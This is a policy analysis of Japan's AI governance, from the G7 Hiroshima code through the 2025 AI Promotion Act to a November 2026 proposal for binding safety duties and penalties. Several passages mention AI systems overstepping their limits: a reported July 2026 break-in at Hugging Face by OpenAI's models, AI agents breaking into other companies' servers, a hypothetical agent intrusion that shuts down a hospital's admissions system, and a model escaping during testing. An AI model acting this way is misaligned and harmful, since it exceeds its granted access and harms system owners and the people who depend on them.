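The G7 moved in the direction Habuka recommended, but that is weak evidence that he or Japan's domestic model was the reason. He admitted that his three steps might look like "the typical pattern that has been repeated in various fields". Others were making similar recommendations at the time. A separate CSIS report, *Advancing Cooperative AI Governance at the 2023 G7 Summit*, also urged the G7 to agree on definitions, coordinate standards and make national rules interoperable. In his later reports, Habuka credits Japan with the outcome but doesn't claim credit for his paper.

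There is better evidence for Japan's influence. In April 2023 the G7 digital ministers called for "agile" governance that was more distributed and involved many stakeholders. They planned to draw on an expert group from the G7 countries that had proposed what it called Agile Governance. The group's package, much like METI's, included reliable certification, effective enforcement and suitable liability rules. Japan had evidently got its ideas into a G7 text. But the passage is in the ministers' section on emerging technologies, not the one on AI governance, and it does not show that those ideas determined the code's content six months later.

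The G7 would probably have produced a voluntary code under any country's presidency, so the code's existence does not show that the other members found Japan's case for soft law persuasive. The G7 has no power to legislate. In October 2023 its members also still disagreed over whether to have a general AI law at all, and the EU had not finished negotiating its own. A binding text would have required some members to accept duties they had not adopted at home and the EU to anticipate the result of its negotiations.

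The code's content may also have come from other sources. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies in all G7 nations", and the American policies they list include voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. Japan can more safely claim to have chosen the subject, brought the members together and kept the project going. In May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that support the process. By January 2026 it had grown to 57 countries and one region.

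The G7's work also influenced its members. Japan put the Hiroshima principles into its AI Guidelines for Business. According to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act said that the code had directly inspired some sections, including one on transparency. The Act's 2021 draft already contained transparency duties, so the code can only have affected later changes to them. Still, if the lawmakers are right, some of the voluntary code's clearest effects were on a binding law.

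### Pluralistic interoperability

By October 2025 Habuka's judgment of the process had become more favorable. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* he argues for "pluralistic interoperability", in which countries keep their own values and legal systems but make their rules work together. He contrasts this with the approach of the United States, which he says is trying to export its values along with its AI products. He thinks Japan could be a trusted "nexus" between these systems, and he calls the Hiroshima principles, code and monitoring process "a successful example of this interoperability approach".

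They are a success if interoperability means a shared vocabulary and a common place to report, but only a preparation for it by the stricter definition in his 2023 paper. They are still far from meeting that definition, according to the same 2025 report, because the EU and Japan enforce different things. In the EU, a company can break the law by failing to follow a required process, such as keeping technical documentation. In Japan, Habuka writes, enforcement depends on whether a harmful outcome has occurred. An EU regulator who accepted a Japanese company's good safety record in place of the documents would be giving up what EU law requires.

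In *Can Japan teach Europe how to balance AI development with democratic values?*, a 2026 podcast from the European think tank ECDPM, Habuka repeated his advice to set goals and leave the methods open. He also argued that European regulators should decide how much risk they will accept. If automated cars were 90 percent safer than human drivers, for example, annual road deaths would fall from 2,500 to 250, and a regulator who banned any machine capable of killing someone would forgo that gain.

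The example makes a good case against demanding perfect safety. Driving is also easier to assess than many other uses of AI, because governments already count road deaths and can compare human and automated drivers. Unfair loan refusals, for example, are much harder to count.

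## How Japan moved from guidelines towards binding duties, 2024 to 2026

In the same year that Habuka gave Europeans this advice, the Japanese government began drafting binding duties for companies that provide the most capable AI. Japan had considered such duties in 2024 but then chose a law without penalties.

### From frontier rules to a light touch

In the first half of 2024, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the government each published a paper that considered legal rules for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI at the time. The AI Strategy Team issued the government's paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), in May. The team discussed when soft law is enough and when hard law should apply, and treated developers of high-impact, high-risk AI as a separate case.

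The AI Policy Study Group, an expert panel under the Cabinet Office, took up the question that July. According to the panel's summary, it met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. It approved a draft in December and issued its interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. Jiji Press (2024) reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* that the panel wanted to limit legal regulation to matters on which companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. But the panel already thought a law was needed for one purpose, to give the government a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information when something went seriously wrong.

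Habuka reviewed the interim report for CSIS later that month. He found its vision very different from that of the two 2024 papers and wrote that Japan was "hitting the brakes on the race to regulate AI". He took the report to mean that Japan would keep regulating AI lightly and sector by sector. That was a fair reading, but the panel's test also left room for stricter law later, because it would justify requiring companies to do what they had failed to do voluntarily.

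### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. In *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the Cabinet Office says the law was introduced because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were uneasy about the technology. The office also wanted the Act to be a model for the world, which went further than Habuka's 2023 claim that Japan was well placed to lead cooperation.

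Most of the Act organizes the government itself. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister joins, and it requires a national basic plan. Three articles matter most to companies:

- Article 7 requires businesses that use AI, including those that offer it as a service, to cooperate with government measures.
- Article 13 has the government draw up guidelines in line with international norms, which in practice means the Hiroshima principles.
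- Article 16 has the government gather information on AI, analyze cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice and other necessary measures.

The Act contains no penalties, so although Article 7 creates a legal duty, it gives the government no way to punish a company that ignores it. A supplementary article requires the government to review how the Act is working as circumstances change, and to act if necessary.

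Article 16 is also limited because its provision on analyzing cases applies only after someone's rights have been infringed. This matches the outcome-based enforcement Habuka described in October 2025. Acting after the harm may be tolerable for a faulty shopping recommendation, which a company can correct, but it is a poor fit for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because correction would come too late.

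### Revising the plans and guidelines

The cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025. According to Hamamoto in *¥1 Trillion and AI Agents*, it included more than ¥1 trillion of investment in AI and an expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, to about 200 staff. The government still gave priority to promoting AI. The law firm White & Case reports in *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* that ¥455.9 billion of the ¥502.7 billion draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI.

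The government published a draft revision of the plan only six months later. By then it was more worried about cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Ministries also issued version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026, and in August a group of experts began revising the guidelines' section on risks.

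These revisions are quick, as agile governance requires, but the method also requires wide participation, and Japan's record on that is worse. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the public had less than a week to comment on the revised plan. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines under the Act. If a national business association struggles to respond in time, a patients' group or a small firm has little chance. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026) that at each of their first three meetings, the experts revising the risk section worked from staff papers that the organizers kept private.

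### The November 2026 proposal

On 28 October 2026 a seven-member working group under the Cabinet Office began reviewing the Act. Its chair was George Shishido, a law professor who had been vice chair of METI's agile governance study group. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting that debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

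The group's staff presented a first draft on 11 November. They divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into a few specific ones and all the rest. They saw a strong need for hard law only where highly capable AI poses one of the specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

日本時事新聞 describes in detail the draft outline that followed on 18 November. The specific risks are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behavior by AI that causes serious disruption. The group rejected a general law covering all AI risks, so the new duties would not cover a hiring program that discriminates, even if it harmed many people.

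Providers of AI services come first because no industry law governs them in that role, whereas criminal law and sector rules already apply to many people who misuse AI. The group may exempt specialized systems that pose little risk. It was also wary of imposing the same duties on a company that merely builds another firm's model into its own product. If a travel agency adds a chatbot that runs on a large developer's model, the developer is better placed to secure it.

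The main legal changes would be as follows.

| Subject | AI Promotion Act | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Guidelines | A legal duty on providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures |
| Information | A duty to cooperate, without penalties | Duties to report serious harm and to answer government demands for reports |
| Government response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, followed by binding orders |
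| Penalties | None | Penalties for breaching a reporting duty or an order |

The safety duty would require a provider to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and to prevent the AI from breaking into other companies' servers by itself, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. The server example closely resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

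Under the penalties the group calls "indirect", the government would first recommend that a provider with poor safeguards improve them, then order it to do so, and could penalize the provider only if it defied the order. This gives companies a chance to correct honest mistakes under a new and still vague duty. But a careless provider could also neglect its safeguards until the government noticed, then obey the order and avoid any penalty. Members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate criminal penalties at the first meeting, but the outline proposes only indirect penalties.

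The scheme would cover foreign providers if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. This is essential because the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, Jiji Press reported (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). The AI Safety Institute would also get a larger role, though the outline doesn't specify how large.

### Why the working group wanted legal force

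The working group pointed to growing fears of AI-assisted attacks and to binding rules in California and the EU. It also gave a domestic reason, reporting that some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16. It did not name the companies or describe the inquiries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refusals concerned a dangerous model or a routine questionnaire.

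Even so, the admission exposes a weakness in the 2025 law. The AI Policy Study Group had singled out access to information as needing legislation, and the Diet responded with a duty that companies could ignore without penalty. One member of the 2026 group said that the voluntary arrangement worked in some places but not others, and that some disclosure might now need hard law. Another asked whether the government should be able to demand a report while harm was only possible. According to the outline, the government needs information at that stage too.

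On 11 November the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic supported legislation most strongly. It called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and backed clear rules for the most advanced developers, with government oversight, incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, and proposed that a report to the Hiroshima process count towards the Japanese duty. Anthropic would benefit from that because it already reports elsewhere, but a company's admission that voluntary measures are insufficient is still good evidence against relying on them alone.

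Google advised against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted incident reporting to fit existing cybersecurity rules and to focus on cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. That would save companies much paperwork, but Japanese regulators would not be told about near misses or foreign incidents, even those involving models sold in Japan.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to be as effective against providers and servers abroad, because otherwise the companies that took precautions in Japan would bear the cost. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of size or nationality.

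The outline accommodates many of these requests, including protection for trade secrets and consistency with foreign rules. That may make the law easier to follow. But all six witnesses were companies, and the working group consisted of academics, lawyers, a technology executive and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. METI's 2021 expert group on AI governance, by contrast, included consumer representatives.

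### When a provider refuses to answer

Suppose an intruder breaks into a Japanese hospital's records and shuts down its admissions system, and the evidence points to an AI agent from an American company with millions of Japanese users. The Cabinet Office asks the company for the agent's activity logs and safety tests. The company refuses, saying they would reveal trade secrets.

Under the present Act, the government can remind the company of its duty to cooperate, study whatever the hospital provides, and send the company non-binding advice. The police could investigate the intrusion as a crime, but they would be looking for a culprit, while the Cabinet Office wants to know whether the same fault threatens other hospitals.

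Under the proposal, the company would have to report the incident without being asked if it counted as serious harm. If the company rejected a demand for more information, the refusal could bring a penalty even if the government had not proved that the agent was unsafe. If the logs showed that the company had failed to restrict what the agent could access, the government could recommend a fix, and order one if the company did nothing.

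Even with the new powers, the government might struggle to collect a fine if the company had no staff or assets in Japan. A small fine might also cost the company less than handing over the logs. The outline contains nothing to help the hospital win compensation, for which it would probably still have to prove negligence.

### What is still undecided

The government's AI strategy panel outlined the draft bill on 27 November. The government still had to complete the bill and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press. Until the Diet passes the bill, the 2025 Act, Japan's general AI law, remains in force unchanged and carries no penalties.

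The most important open question is which models count as highly capable. The working group looked at the computation thresholds in the EU and California, but a member warned that the computation needed for a given level of ability will fall, so the law should also measure what a model can do. The outline published on 18 November has no threshold of either kind and doesn't specify the type or size of the penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to ¥100 million and prison terms of up to a year, but neither figure appears in the Jiji report or in IT之家's account of Kyodo's report, so both should be treated as unconfirmed.

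The law's reach is uncertain in two other ways. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help, and members asked what the government could do if nobody knew who the developer was. The group had also not yet decided how to treat research and development before a service is released. A model that escapes during testing may have no users in Japan, so a criterion based on domestic use could miss it. The EU faces a similar question about its AI Act.

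### Reform to make AI easier to use

Japan is also continuing what Habuka called regulation *for* AI. In January 2026 its data protection authority completed a draft amendment to the privacy law that would make it easier to train AI models by lifting some consent requirements, as MLex reported in *Japan to amend data privacy law to facilitate AI training* (2026). The draft also included a stronger penalty for abusing data. The Diet passed wide-ranging amendments to the law on 10 July. They introduced administrative fines, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). The law also applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan to serve them.

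On 24 November, three days before the outline of the AI bill, another government panel met for the first time at the Digital Agency. It is considering which tasks now reserved for licensed professionals could be done by AI, and who is responsible for contracts that an AI agent makes, such as an order that exceeds its user's budget. 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel planned to set out its basic approach by the end of the year. Its work continues the Digital Rincho's review of rules that require a person. But when AI replaces the person doing a task, a victim loses the person they would normally hold responsible, so the government can't leave liability until after the reform.

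### Failure of soft law, or agile governance at work?

One way to read these events is that soft law failed where the risks were most serious. Japan relied on cooperation, some companies withheld it, and the government concluded that it needed orders and penalties. The 2024 papers make this reading harder to dismiss, because Japan had already considered legislation on frontier AI and put it aside. On this view, the 2026 revision mostly makes up for time the government lost by choosing the lighter option.

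A defender of agile governance would reply that the method always allowed for hard law, since it involves revising the rules when the facts change. The Act had a review clause, and the government outlined an amendment less than 15 months after the Act took full effect. The new duties would cover only a small group of providers and a few extreme risks. They also meet the interim report's test for legislation, because some companies had not acted voluntarily. In 2024 there was also less evidence that AI agents would break into other companies' systems.

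Habuka's CSIS reports and his appearance on a February 2026 panel both predate the proposal, so neither reading should be attributed to him. Digital Watch summarizes the panel in *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026).

The two readings are partly compatible, because one judges the rules of 2025 and the other judges the process for changing them. But if every change of law counts as evidence of agility, no failure could count against the process. A fairer test is whether the government noticed the problem through its own monitoring and corrected it before serious harm occurred. Japan does fairly well on speed, provided that the Diet passes the bill soon. It does less well on monitoring, because the companies' refusals deprived the government of information that the process depends on.

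METI's study group had anticipated this difficulty in its 2022 liability scheme, which would have fined companies that refused to cooperate after an accident. The 2026 proposal would similarly impose penalties for withholding information or defying an order rather than for the original failure. It therefore brings Japan closer to agile governance as METI first designed it, and further from the largely voluntary version that Habuka described to the G7 in 2023.
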